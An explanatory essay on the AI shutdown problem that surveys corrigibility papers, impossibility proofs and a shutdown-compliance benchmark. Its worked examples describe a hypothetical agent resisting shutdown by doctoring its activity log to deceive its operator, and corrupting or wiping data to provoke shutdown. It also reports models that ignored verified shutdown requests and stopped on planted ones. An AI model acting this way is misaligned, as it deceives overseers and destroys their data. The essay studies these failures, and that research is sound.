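# Utility functions that make an agent both accept and avoid causing its own shutdown

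## What is asked of an agent that accepts shutdown but does not cause it?

The shutdown problem in decision theory and AI safety is how to design an artificial agent that shuts down when people tell it to, doesn't try to influence whether they tell it to, and does useful work the rest of the time. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) formulated the problem the way most people now discuss it in *Corrigibility*. They looked for a utility function that would make an agent behave this way but did not find one.

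A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Because an act can usually lead to several outcomes, the agent compares acts by their expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The agent doesn't need to feel anything to do this. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) offers readers who dislike talk of machines wanting things another way to read it: the agent acts as though it wanted them, much as a chess program acts as though it wanted checkmate.

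Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records into a new database. The outcome is worth 10 if all the records are moved and 2 if only half are. These numbers are the task value, the part of the utility that measures how well the agent's ordinary work has gone. Halfway through, the agent can either shut down or carry on with a 90% chance of finishing. Shutting down leaves the records half moved, for a utility of 2. Carrying on has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. The agent therefore prefers carrying on by a margin of 7.2, even though its utility function assigns no value to survival itself.

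*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that an agent's motive to avoid shutdown comes from maximising expected utility, not from a built-in instinct, because a machine that has been shut down cannot achieve the objective its makers gave it. *Shutdown problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) observes that even a goal as modest as bringing someone coffee implies avoiding shutdown.

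A motive like this is harmless in an agent that cannot act on it. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is easy to switch off because, as Thornley points out, it does not know that anyone could switch it off and could not stop them anyway. But an agent that can use the web and talk to people could disable its off-switch, copy itself to another server, or make promises and threats.

Researchers disagree about how widespread the motive would be. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human wishes, and that what helps with one goal need not help with the whole set. That seems right, but it also restates the design question, because whether the agent has a reason to resist depends on which outcomes get high utility, and the designer is trying to choose those utilities.

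The same utility function can also give the agent a reason to shut itself down, even if its operators have told it to keep running. Suppose the agent is stuck and is holding files that a human engineer needs. If it keeps running, the records stay half moved, which is worth 2, whereas shutting down lets the engineer finish the move, which is worth 10. The task value depends on the state of the records, no matter who moves them, so the agent does better on the task by shutting down.

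### The demands

Soares and colleagues picture a shutdown button. The programmers have a utility function for the agent's normal work, which they suspect contains mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function that meets five demands:

1. If the programmers press the button, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent the press.
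3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to get it pressed in some other way.
4. The agent has an incentive to build subagents and successors only so far as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. In every other respect the agent pursues its normal work.

The main difficulty is building an agent that neither prevents the button press nor causes it, since a change that helps with one demand tends to hurt the other. Yudkowsky divides the problem differently, into two jobs. The first is to write a utility function that really means "suspend yourself safely to disk" and does not permit, say, a hidden copy that keeps pursuing the old goal. The second is to build an agent that adopts that function when someone flips a switch, and that does not want to flip the switch or block it. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers have done the first job, and admit that this assumption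 is unrealistic.

Thornley, a philosopher, cuts the list to three requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. This shorter list omits subagents and other parts of what Soares and colleagues call *corrigibility*, an agent's readiness to accept correction. For example, it does not require the agent to repair a broken button or let programmers change its goals.

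Without the clause about competence, the problem is trivial, because a brick never interferes with its off-switch. Thornley wants agents that are both "shutdownable" and "useful" because, if the only agents that shut down reliably are useless, developers may choose to build useful agents that don't shut down reliably.

### Obeying an instruction and influencing it

These lists mix requirements that apply at two different times. In the model that Soares and colleagues use, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and then the agent acts again. The agent obeys or disobeys in its second action, but any tampering with the programmers' decision happens in its first, before there is a command to obey.

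The shutdown instruction is the human's current command, either to shut down or to keep running. Compliance means following that instruction, so the agent does not block shutdown when told to shut down and does not shut down when told to keep running. Steering means acting to change whether the human will tell the agent to shut down.

"Causing shutdown" can mean shutting down or making a press of the shutdown button more likely. The two get confused partly because authors use the same words for both. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) represents each act as a pair [a, x], where a is 1 if the agent is off and 0 if it is on, and x is what becomes of the task. The current instruction is a*. Leaving aside the option of handing the decision to a human, the agent can do nothing (keep the status quo),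 BLOCK (keep running) or CAUSE (shut down). It must never BLOCK when a* = 1 or CAUSE when a* = 0. Thornley also has an option called Cause, alongside Prevent and Leave, but these options concern a button press that has not happened yet. If the agent chooses Leave, the probability of a press is g. Prevent lowers it below g, and Cause raises it above g.

In Benavoli and colleagues' model, "causing shutdown" means disobeying a standing order, while in the other paper it means interfering with a future order. The instruction in Benavoli and colleagues' model is already fixed when the agent chooses, so both of its shutdown requirements amount to obeying that instruction. An agent could meet both requirements and still try to influence the operator's later instructions.

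Suppose the database agent obeys every instruction it receives, however its builders achieved that, and its utility is the task value. At noon the operator will read the activity log, which contains an odd entry. The agent estimates a one-half chance that the operator will react by shutting it down. If that happens, the agent stops with the records half moved. Otherwise, it finishes the task.

Leaving the log alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. The agent could instead rewrite the entry so that it looks routine. If the time this takes reduces task value by 1 unit and the rewrite lowers the chance of shutdown to one in ten, rewriting is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, so the agent rewrites the log. If the operator still orders a shutdown, the agent stops at once. It therefore complies with every shutdown order, even though it has deceived the operator, whose judgement the button was meant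 to serve.

Thorstad argues that an agent's preference for staying on need not survive a request to stop, and gives the example of a dog that picks something up on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but when its owner says to drop it, the dog would rather drop it. The argument works well for obedience, but some dogs that drop things when told also learn to eat them where their owners won't see and tell them to stop.

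Current shutdown tests of AI systems mostly measure obedience. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a shutdown request partway through records of agents working on programming tasks and tested how seven models responded. The models could check a signature to confirm that the request came from the authorised operator. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one standard set of programming tasks, in 3.6% on another, and in 1.4% on sessions recorded from real developers. The highest single rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings. Some models confirmed that the request was genuine and kept working anyway, often citing unfinished work.

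An agent that accepts shutdown should also keep working when its operator wants it to. Biyani and colleagues tested this by planting unsigned shutdown requests in the files that an agent reads during its task. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 requests, Fable 5 for one, and Qwen for none.

The best models score well, but these scores measure only compliance. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant. The log-editing agent would also get a perfect score. They suggest that a test would have to let agents influence whether and when the request arrives to catch such an agent.

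### Why causing shutdown counts as a fault

The ban on an agent causing its own shutdown needs more explanation than the ban on preventing it, because an agent that prefers to be switched off sounds reassuring.

An agent that wants to be shut down and can reach its own shutdown button will press it. This wastes the company's money but does little other harm. Soares and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which the agent wants to be shut down but cannot reach the button. People press shutdown buttons when something is going badly wrong, so the agent has a reason to make that happen.

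In a variant of the example with noon and the log, the designers worry that the agent will resist shutdown, so they make a shutdown on the operator's orders worth 20 to it, whatever the state of the records. Leaving things alone is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15. Suppose that corrupting a few hundred customer records lowers the agent's utility by 1 in either case and raises the chance of a shutdown to 90%. Corrupting them is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18, so the agent does it. It places no value on the damage itself, and would have alarmed the operator by a method that reduced its utility less if one had been available.

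Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, accept that the incentive exists and defend such agents anyway. They propose building AI whose *only* final goal is to be shut down, and putting barriers in its way so that doing what people ask is the easiest route to shutdown for an agent of ordinary ability. They call this an "unfriendly environment". For example, the shutdown button could be in a safe protected by cryptographic codes, and the operators could offer access in return for finished work. Designers worried about an agent getting onto the internet could store the shutdown procedure on a website. A robot could work in a locked room, with the button in the room next door.

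Each barrier matches a dangerous ability. An agent that cannot hack does its chores, but one that learns to hack opens the safe and turns itself off, which reveals the new ability to its makers. Martin, Everitt and Hutter had already suggested self-destruction as a tripwire in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), but warned that a suicidal agent "will pose a safety risk in itself". Goldstein and Robinson add two further advantages of shutdown as a goal. It is easier to define than human flourishing, for instance as computing use below some threshold. An agent that achieves it also stops acting, whereas one that has made its thousand paperclips may recount them forever to be sure.

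*Shutdown-Seeking AI* argues that if an agent misbehaves to provoke its own shutdown, its environment was badly designed and can be fixed. For example, an agent asked for cute pictures of animals might produce disturbing ones to get itself turned off. The operators would turn it off and use what they learned to make misbehaviour less rewarding in the next version. One method is a slow shutdown, in which a misbehaving agent loses so much computing power that it can't go on manipulating anyone, but is not quite turned off. A forum version of the essay suggests another method, with separate buttons for a "happy" shutdown, which the agent wants, and a "sad" one, which it wants to avoid.

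An agent that values shutdown will avoid causing it only if doing its work has higher expected utility. Suppose a database agent gets utility 1 from a prompt shutdown and 0 otherwise. If it does its work, it will be shut down on finishing with probability 0.8. If it wipes the customer table, someone will shut it down within minutes with probability 0.99, so it wipes the table. Now suppose the operators commit to responding to a wipe with a slow shutdown, which is worth 0.5 to the agent. Wiping the table is then worth about 0.5 and working is worth 0.8, so the agent works. This result depends on the operators not switching the agent off completely while it is destroying their data.

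A commenter on the forum version argued that an ordinary AI takes a risk if it threatens people to get money for a staples factory, because they would naturally respond by shutting it down, and then it would get no staples. If the AI wants to be shut down, that response gives it what it wants. The commenter added that hard jobs, the kind for which anyone would want a very capable agent, are usually much easier to fail at disastrously than to do well. Goldstein and Robinson's case for learning from mistakes is persuasive when the mistake is an ugly picture. It is weaker when the agent has to do something frightening enough to make people shut it down, because the first mistake may then cause serious harm.

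*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) gives the most developed recent version of the idea. It makes shutdown the agent's primary goal and ordinary helpfulness its fallback when it cannot shut down. The agent sits inside two nested sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, with an off-switch between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any worrying ability can escape it and reach the switch. If the worry is manipulation, solving puzzles about other people's states of mind could open the inner sandbox, as long as the puzzles are easier than manipulating an actual person. An agent clever enough to provoke its operators into shutting it down would then have a quicker way to shut down without them.

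That answers the objection for abilities the designers foresee. Conitzer acknowledges that a guarantee would require an exit for every dangerous ability, no sudden leaps past the point where the exits work, an agent that leaves at the first opportunity, and people who stop building stronger systems once one has turned itself off. Lesser worries include an agent that wastes time looking for exits, or a society that comes to depend on a system that one day finds an exit.

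Training could also give the agent the wrong goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose makers want it to shut down, but which learns to treat steps *towards* shutdown as rewarding in themselves. Such an agent may stay on indefinitely to keep taking those steps.

Shutdown-seeking agents may still work, but their safety depends on their surroundings. Soares and colleagues want a utility function that gives the agent no reason to provoke anyone into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson's agent does have that reason, so its surroundings must make provocation not worthwhile for every kind of harm the agent could cause.

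Thorstad's narrower dissent drops the ban on causing shutdown requests. In Thorstad's version of the problem, the agent must shut down on request in specified circumstances, must not try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad is concerned with existential catastrophe, and if an agent's own actions are about to lead to one, it is hard to see what would be wrong with the agent encouraging people to turn it off.

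If the database agent discovers that its next step will delete the only backup, its operators would want to know, even though the news makes them more likely to press the shutdown button. The ban on causing shutdown, sensibly read, does not require the agent to stay silent. Soares and colleagues say that some acts that raise the chance of a press are not manipulative, and they want a corrigible agent to tell its programmers when a safety measure breaks. In Thornley's model, trying to cause the press *challenges* human control over the button. An accurate warning leaves the operators in control and gives them better information.

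The ban excludes an agent that prefers that people press the button and acts to make them do so. Thorstad's competence clause rules out some of these agents, since one that wrecks its own task to get attention is hardly pursuing its goals well. It would not rule out an agent that competently pursues goals that include being switched off. An exception for emergencies is hard to write into a utility function, which only assigns numbers to outcomes. If being off has higher utility than being on whenever a catastrophe is imminent, the agent has a reason to give an honest warning, but it has the same reason to exaggerate the danger or stage a smaller accident that will get a faster response. It will choose whichever option has the highest expected utility.

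## Why can no fixed value for being shut down meet both demands?

The database agent doctored its log to stay on when a shutdown was worth 2 to it, and corrupted records to get itself turned off when a shutdown was worth 20. No value in between would make the agent obey both possible instructions. Some value in between would stop it from steering its operators, but that value has to match the value of the agent's other prospects almost exactly, and those prospects change.

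### Obeying both instructions

Benavoli and colleagues prove the result about obedience in their model of pairs [a, x], where a is 1 for off and 0 for on, and x is the task result. The task result can be a gamble, such as carrying on with a 90% chance of finishing, in which case its value already averages over the possible outcomes. Under the instruction a*, the status quo is the pair [a*, o], in which the agent does as it was told and the task ends in o. BLOCK means choosing some pair [0, x] instead, and CAUSE means choosing some pair [1, y]. The agent's payoff is the human's utility, so it has no separate goals.

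Benavoli and colleagues add a third demand to the two about obedience:

- **D1:** when the human says to shut down, BLOCK is always worse than the alternatives.
- **D2:** when the human says to keep running, CAUSE is always worse than the alternatives.
- **D3:** the ranking of task results does not depend on whether the agent is on or off, and the ranking of on and off does not depend on the task result.

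"Always" means for every choice of o, x and y, however tempting the disobedient option is.

The technical name for D3 is mutual preferential independence. In *CONJOINT MEASUREMENT TOOLS FOR MCDM*, an introduction to measuring preferences between options with several attributes, Bouyssou and Pirlot explain that under independence, a person's preference between two options does not depend on what the options have in common. Their example of a preference that violates this condition is the choice of wine at dinner. Most gourmets want red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so they can't rank the wines until they know the main course. By contrast, Benavoli and colleagues treat the shutdown command as an emergency stop, whose value should not depend on what the machine was doing when someone pressed it.

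If D3 holds, the utility is additive, meaning it is the sum of one number for being on or off and another for the task result. D3 guarantees that the possible task results rank in the same order whether the agent is on or off, so the only remaining question is how far being off shifts them all up or down. One number for each result and one for the shift are therefore enough to reproduce the whole ranking.

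Independence does not always give an additive utility. Ng (2023), in *A BASIC SET OF CANCELLATION VIOLATING SEQUENCES FOR FINITE TWO-DIMENSIONAL NON-ADDITIVE MEASUREMENT*, states the exact condition for two attributes with finitely many levels each. The ranking must contain no list of preferences in which each attribute level appears equally often among the preferred options and the rejected ones. In such a list, both sides would have the same total utility, but an additive utility must give each preferred option a higher sum than the option it is preferred to. Some independent rankings break this condition when both attributes have at least three levels. An on/off switch has only two, so independence is enough to give an additive utility here.

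Suppose that being off has a fixed value s and being on has a fixed value r, whatever the human has said. Let v(x) be the task value of x, and let m be the difference between the best and worst task values.

If the human says to shut down, D1 requires every way of being off to beat every way of staying on. The hardest case sets the worst task result with the agent off against the best task result with the agent on, and being off must win even then. So

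s > r + m.

If the human says to keep running, D2 requires the reverse. Staying on with the worst task result must beat being off with the best one, so

r > s + m.

Putting the second inequality into the first gives s > r + m > s + 2m, and therefore 0 > 2m. But m is the distance from the worst value to the best, which cannot be negative, so no choice of s and r satisfies both demands.

At D2, the right-hand side of the inequality in the printed proof contains the task value of x, but it should be the task value of y. This slip is harmless because the proof then takes the largest gap over all task results, which is m either way.

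The database agent's task values run from 2 to 10, so m is 8. To meet both demands, being off would have to be worth over 8 more than being on, and also over 8 less. In the table, being on is worth zero, and being off has one of three values. In the middle column, the operator tells the agent to shut down with the records half moved, though the agent could finish moving them if it kept running. In the last column, the operator tells the agent to keep running although it is stuck, and an engineer could finish the move if the agent shut down.

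| Value of being off | Told to shut down | Told to keep running |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | Blocks (10 for carrying on, −7 for stopping) | Complies (2 for carrying on, 1 for stopping) |
| 0 | Blocks (10 for carrying on, 2 for stopping) | Shuts itself down (2 for carrying on, 10 for stopping) |
| 9 | Complies (10 for carrying on, 11 for stopping) | Shuts itself down (2 for carrying on, 19 for stopping) |

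Any value between −8 and 8 is worse than an extreme value, which at least secures obedience to one of the two instructions. With an intermediate value, the agent will disobey either instruction if the task gives it enough reason.

### Is addition to blame?

A more flexible utility function, one that doesn't simply add the two numbers, still can't meet both demands if it ignores the human's instruction. A shorter derivation, which is not in Benavoli and colleagues' paper and doesn't use D3, shows this. Let o, x and y all be the same task result, t, so that the outcomes differ only in whether the agent is on or off. The agent must rank [1, t] above [0, t] when the human says to shut down, and below it when the human says to keep running. A utility function that ignores the instruction gives each pair the same number in both cases, whatever its formula, so it can't produce both rankings.

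D3 still matters for anyone who wants the agent to be useful. It concerns how results rank, so it is consistent with the fact that shutdown affects which results the agent can reach. If the operator turns the database agent off halfway through, the records stay half moved. Fully moved records are still better than half-moved ones whether the agent is on or off, just as a gourmet still prefers white wine with fish when the restaurant has run out of it.

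Some cases look more like the wine. Half-moved records may be better than untouched ones while the agent is on, because it is still finishing the job, but worse once it is off, because untouched records at least leave the old database working. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors blame reversals like this on a poor choice of attributes. That explanation fits here, because "half moved" describes a stage of the work. If x describes how the records finally end up, the reversal goes away.

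The problem remains even if the agent can never get the same task result by shutting down as by staying on. Suppose its only options are to stop with the records half moved or to carry on and finish moving them. It has these two options whether it is told to stop or to carry on. If its ranking of them ignores the instruction, it will choose the same one both times and so disobey one of the instructions.

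Thorstad describes a subtler effect of the instruction to shut down. The instruction is evidence that carrying on may end badly, so it can change what the agent expects without changing how it ranks outcomes. Carrying on was worth 9.2 to the database agent and stopping was worth 2. Suppose the instruction convinces the agent that carrying on has a 10% chance of wrecking the database, an outcome worth −100. Carrying on is now worth 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 9.2 = −1.72, which is less than 2, so the agent stops.

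This can make the agent obey, perhaps in many of the cases Thorstad cares about, where the danger is catastrophic. But it works only while the agent thinks the operator knows something it doesn't. If the agent has checked the backups and puts the chance of a wreck at 1%, carrying on is worth about 8.1, so it ignores the request. D1 has no exception for an agent that is confident the operator is wrong, and an operator who suspects a fault in the agent's judgement would not want one.

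### Before anyone presses the button

The remaining option is to let the value of being off depend on the instruction. In the simple version that Soares and colleagues start from, the agent has its normal work utility if nobody presses the shutdown button. If somebody does, it gets a fixed amount, c, for shutting down and less for doing anything else, so it shuts down after a press however small c is. The problem arises before the press, while the agent can still influence whether it happens.

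The size of c matters only in relation to the other values in the agent's utility function. Adding 100 to every number in the function, or doubling every number, doesn't change the agent's choices. But before the button press, the agent has to weigh c against the value of its ordinary work.

Let w be the value of the work if the agent behaves normally and nobody presses the button, and let p be the chance that nobody does. Behaving normally has an expected utility of

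p × w + (1 − p) × c.

Now give the agent a manipulative act that lowers the value of its work by k and raises the chance of no press by d. The act has an expected utility of

(p + d) × (w − k) + (1 − p − d) × c.

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves d × (w − k − c) − p × k. The first part is what the agent gains by shifting some probability from being shut down to carrying on. The second part is what it loses in the cases where nobody would have pressed the button anyway. The gain is larger than the loss when

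c < w − k − (p × k) / d.

This is Soares and colleagues' Theorem 1. For any act of this kind, the agent prefers the manipulation if shutdown is worth less than some threshold.

Theorem 2 covers an act that costs k and makes a press more likely, lowering the chance of no press by d. The same subtraction shows that the agent prefers this act when

c > w − k + (p × k) / d.

In the example with the log, w is 10 and p is 0.5. Rewriting the log or corrupting customer records lowers the agent's payoff by 1, but only if the agent goes on working, because Soares and colleagues fix the payoff for shutdown, c, in advance. Rewriting the log raises the chance of no press from 0.5 to 0.9, so the agent gains by doing it whenever c is below 9 − 0.5/0.4 = 7.75. Corrupting the records lowers that chance from 0.5 to 0.1, so the agent gains by doing it whenever c is above 9 + 0.5/0.4 = 10.25.

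| Payoff for shutdown (c) | Leave things alone | Rewrite the log | Corrupt records | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 | Rewrites the log |
| 7 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 7.2 | Rewrites the log |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Leaves things alone |
| 12 | 11 | 9.3 | 11.7 | Corrupts records |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 | Corrupts records |

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* uses a casino example to show that the theorems apply beyond shutdown. An even chance of winning $100 or $10 is worth $55. If the casino offers to cut the large prize to $90 and raise the chance of winning it to 75%, the gamble is worth $70, and the gambler should accept. Whenever one prize is bigger than the other, people will give up some money for better odds of winning it. Likewise, an agent that maximises expected utility will give up some utility to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed, whenever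 it values one outcome more than the other.

The theorems also cover acts that aren't manipulative. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends extra effort on making sure a new subagent will accept correction. This takes the agent away from some of its work and may reassure the programmers, so it meets the conditions of Theorem 1, yet nobody would object to it. Some manipulative acts take nothing away from the agent's work, and for those any difference between c and w is enough to give the agent an incentive.

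The thresholds also depend on how well the manipulation works. Suppose rewriting the log lowers the chance of a press by only one percentage point. The threshold for rewriting it then falls to 9 − 0.5/0.01 = −41, and the agent leaves the log alone even if a shutdown is worth nothing to it. Good oversight therefore makes up for a badly chosen payoff, but only until the agent gets better at deceiving its overseers.

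### The balancing value

If c is between 7.75 and 10.25, neither rewriting the log nor corrupting records leaves the agent better off. If each act lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025, and as that amount approaches zero, the range narrows to 10 alone. Soares and colleagues therefore set c equal to the most utility that the agent could get if nobody pressed the button, which is 10 for the database agent.

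At this value, behaving normally is worth 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent gains nothing by changing the odds of a press and can only end up worse off if it gives something up to change them. In the casino version, a red box and a blue box each contain $100, and a coin flip determines which one the gambler gets. The casino offers to raise the chance of the red box to 75% if it can take $10 out of the blue one. The gambler should refuse, because the deal would reduce a certain $100 to an average of $97.50.

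The balance removes the agent's incentive to influence whether it is shut down, but doesn't always give it a reason not to. Suppose the agent is certain that someone will shut it down if it wipes the customer table. The damage to its work would count only if nobody pressed the button, so wiping the table has a utility of exactly 10, the same as doing the job. The agent has no incentive to cause its own shutdown, as Soares and colleagues demanded, but it is indifferent between finishing the migration and wiping the table.

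A bigger difficulty is that the designers fix c, but w changes with the agent's prospects. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that wins the lottery. It can now achieve much more through its normal work, so it has a reason to prevent its shutdown. If an agent's prospects get worse, it has a reason to cause its own shutdown.

With c fixed at 10, neither corrupting records nor rewriting the log raises the database agent's expected utility as long as its work is worth between 9.75 and 12.25. Small changes in the work's value within that range therefore don't give it a reason to do either. But if it discovers at eleven o'clock that a disk is failing and the best result it can now hope for is worth 6, leaving things alone is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, while corrupting records is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, so it tries to get itself shut down. If it discovers instead that it has time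 to move a second database, for a total of 14, leaving things alone is worth 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12, while rewriting the log is worth 0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 10 = 12.7, so the same utility function leads it to try to avoid shutdown.

Better forecasting by the designers would not fix this. In another game from *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, the casino attendant tosses a coin under a cloth and puts $100 in the blue box if it landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. The gambler gets the blue box unless someone presses a button, in which case the gambler gets a red box containing $50. That $50 is a perfect forecast of the blue box's average value, so the gambler has no reason to care about the button while the coin is covered. Once the attendant lifts the cloth, the gambler wants someone to press the button if the coin shows tails and wants to stop them if it shows heads. To remove both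 incentives, the red box would have to contain nothing after tails and $100 after heads, so its contents would have to depend on the result of the toss. Utility indifference is an attempt to build that adjustment into the agent's utility function.

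## How far does the impossibility reach beyond additive utility?

The results so far apply to agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley proves three theorems about agents that only rank their options, and these theorems rule out most of the obvious designs.

The theorems are about an agent's preferences between lotteries over trajectories. A trajectory is everything the agent does and everything that happens to it, up to its shutdown. A lottery is a set of trajectories with the probability the agent assigns to each. The designer doesn't have to know how strong the agent's preferences are.

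### Acting on a preference about the button

The First Theorem concerns a moment when the agent can influence only one thing, which is whether someone presses its shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice costs nothing and changes only the chance of a press, not what happens afterwards in either case. Thornley assumes six things about the agent:

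1. Option Set Independence: its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries it could choose.
2. Backward Induction: it predicts what it would do or get at the next step after each act, and judges its acts by those predictions.
3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: if two trajectories differ only in whether it tried to influence the button, it is indifferent between them.
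4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
5. Transitivity: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
6. Better Chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers a press.

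The database agent illustrates how the proof works. It would rather finish moving the records than stop halfway, and there is a 50% chance that the operator will shut it down at noon. Suppose it can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, without giving anything up in either case.

"Finishing" covers three prospects, because a trajectory includes whatever the agent did about the button beforehand. Conditions 3 and 4 make the agent indifferent between these three prospects, and likewise between the three versions of "stopping halfway". By Transitivity, if the agent prefers finishing to stopping halfway in one version, it does so in all of them. By Better Chances, it prefers a 90% chance of finishing to a 50% chance, and 50% to 10%. By Backward Induction, the agent believes its three acts offer these chances, so it prevents the press. Option Set Independence allows the proof to compare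 two prospects at a time, regardless of what else is available.

The proof does not depend on how strongly the agent prefers to finish. Soares and colleagues showed that agents with utility functions often have an incentive to interfere with the button. This theorem also gives conditions under which an agent will act on that incentive. The theorem does not account for requests to stop that arrive before the agent chooses, and Thorstad thinks such requests would change what many agents prefer.

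### Infinite priority is not an exit

The six conditions do not include the Archimedean property, the condition that no good is infinitely more valuable than another. One proposed repair gives up this property by ranking compliance above any amount of task value. The following derivation, which is not in Thornley's paper, shows that this ranking alone is not enough to avoid the First Theorem.

Suppose the agent gives each prospect two scores. The first is its expected compliance, where following the current instruction counts as 1 and disobeying it counts as 0. The second is its expected task value, which the agent uses only to break ties in the first. Then no gain in expected task value can make up for any loss of expected compliance.

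This agent can meet all six conditions. Its ranking is transitive and doesn't depend on what else is available. Moving probability towards a prospect with a better pair of scores always improves the average pair, as Better Chances requires. Moving probability between prospects with identical pairs leaves the average unchanged. If the compliance score covers only obedience to the instruction the operator actually gives, the agent is also indifferent to having tampered with the button.

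At noon the agent will obey whatever the operator says, so preventing a press, leaving the button alone and causing a press all score 1 for compliance. The task value breaks the tie. Preventing a press is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, leaving the button alone is worth 6, and causing a press is worth 2.8. The agent therefore prevents the press, even though it puts obedience above any amount of task value.

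A designer could stop the agent here by adding a penalty for tampering to the first score, but this would work only because it breaks condition 3. A large finite penalty would break the same condition and stop the agent in this example just as well.

### How rarely an agent can be indifferent

The First Theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. In the example with the log, the agent had no preference when shutdown was worth exactly 10. The Second Theorem concerns how often such a tie can occur.

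It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which requires the agent to rank one of any two lotteries at least as high as the other. A complete agent that prefers neither of two options is therefore indifferent between them. The theorem states that if the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it prefers anything better than X to Y, and it prefers Y to anything worse than X.

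Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its trajectory can be short or long, and in either case it discovers between zero and five facts. If it is competent, it prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them.

To see why, suppose the agent were indifferent between a short trajectory with three facts and two long ones, with four and five facts. It would then have to be indifferent between the two long ones, but it prefers the one with five. Each short trajectory can therefore tie with at most one long trajectory, which leaves at least 30 pairs in which the agent has a preference about when it shuts down.

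The share of possible ties falls as the agent becomes more discriminating. If it could discover from zero to 100 facts, at most 101 of the 10,201 pairs could be ties, or about 1%. Real agents won't have such tidy preferences, as Thornley acknowledges, but a useful agent needs many preferences between trajectories of the same length, and those preferences force it to have many between trajectories of different lengths.

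### What a patient agent will pay

The First Theorem assumes that an agent gives up nothing by interfering with its off-switch, which is unrealistic. Interfering takes time that the agent could have used for its work, and losing that time might be enough to deter it. The Third Theorem shows why a designer can't rely on this deterrent.

This theorem uses numbers only to record how well the agent does at each step. Suppose one fact is worth one unit. To be even modestly useful, the agent should prefer discovering 0 facts now and 101 at the next step to discovering 50 now and 0 at the next step. Suppose also that adding a step with no discoveries just before shutdown makes no difference to it. It then prefers "0 facts, 101 facts, shutdown" to "50 facts, shutdown", so it would give up 50 facts now to keep running long enough to discover 101.

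The general argument works whether the agent likes or dislikes being shut down. Take an agent that expects to discover 50 facts at each of two steps. Suppose it would rather have 40 and then 75, but would not accept 60 and then 25. It now compares 50 and 50 with 50 facts followed by shutdown:

- If it prefers to keep running, then by Transitivity it also prefers 40 and 75 to 50 followed by shutdown, so it will give up 10 facts now to avoid shutdown.
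- If it prefers shutdown, then it also prefers 50 followed by shutdown to 60 and 25, so it will give up 10 facts now to bring shutdown about.
- If it is indifferent, both of these preferences follow.

Completeness guarantees that one of these cases holds. The theorem also assumes that the agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same shutdown time and the same score at every step. Patience makes the agent useful, but it also makes the agent willing to give up more to interfere with the button.

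This limits how many facts the agent would give up to interfere with the switch, but doesn't determine how many it would have to give up. If disabling the switch lost the agent more facts than it could ever recover, it would leave the switch alone. Thornley considers training agents to be impatient for this reason, by rewarding early discoveries more than late ones. But an agent with no patience at all would be nearly useless. With any other agent, the operators would have to ensure that interference always loses more facts than the agent is willing to give up, even while the agent looks for methods that lose fewer.

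### A result about reward signals

Nayebi (2025) states an impossibility that sounds broader still in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. Proposition 1 concerns agents that receive a numerical reward at each step and maximise the total, with later rewards counting for less. It states that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' demands across a certain class of environments.

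Each of these environments has an OFF action, a REWIRE action and some catastrophic states. OFF shuts the agent down and gives it a reward of zero from then on. REWIRE replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice the largest genuine reward. The catastrophic states are ones that people regard as terrible but the reward function scores as mildly good.

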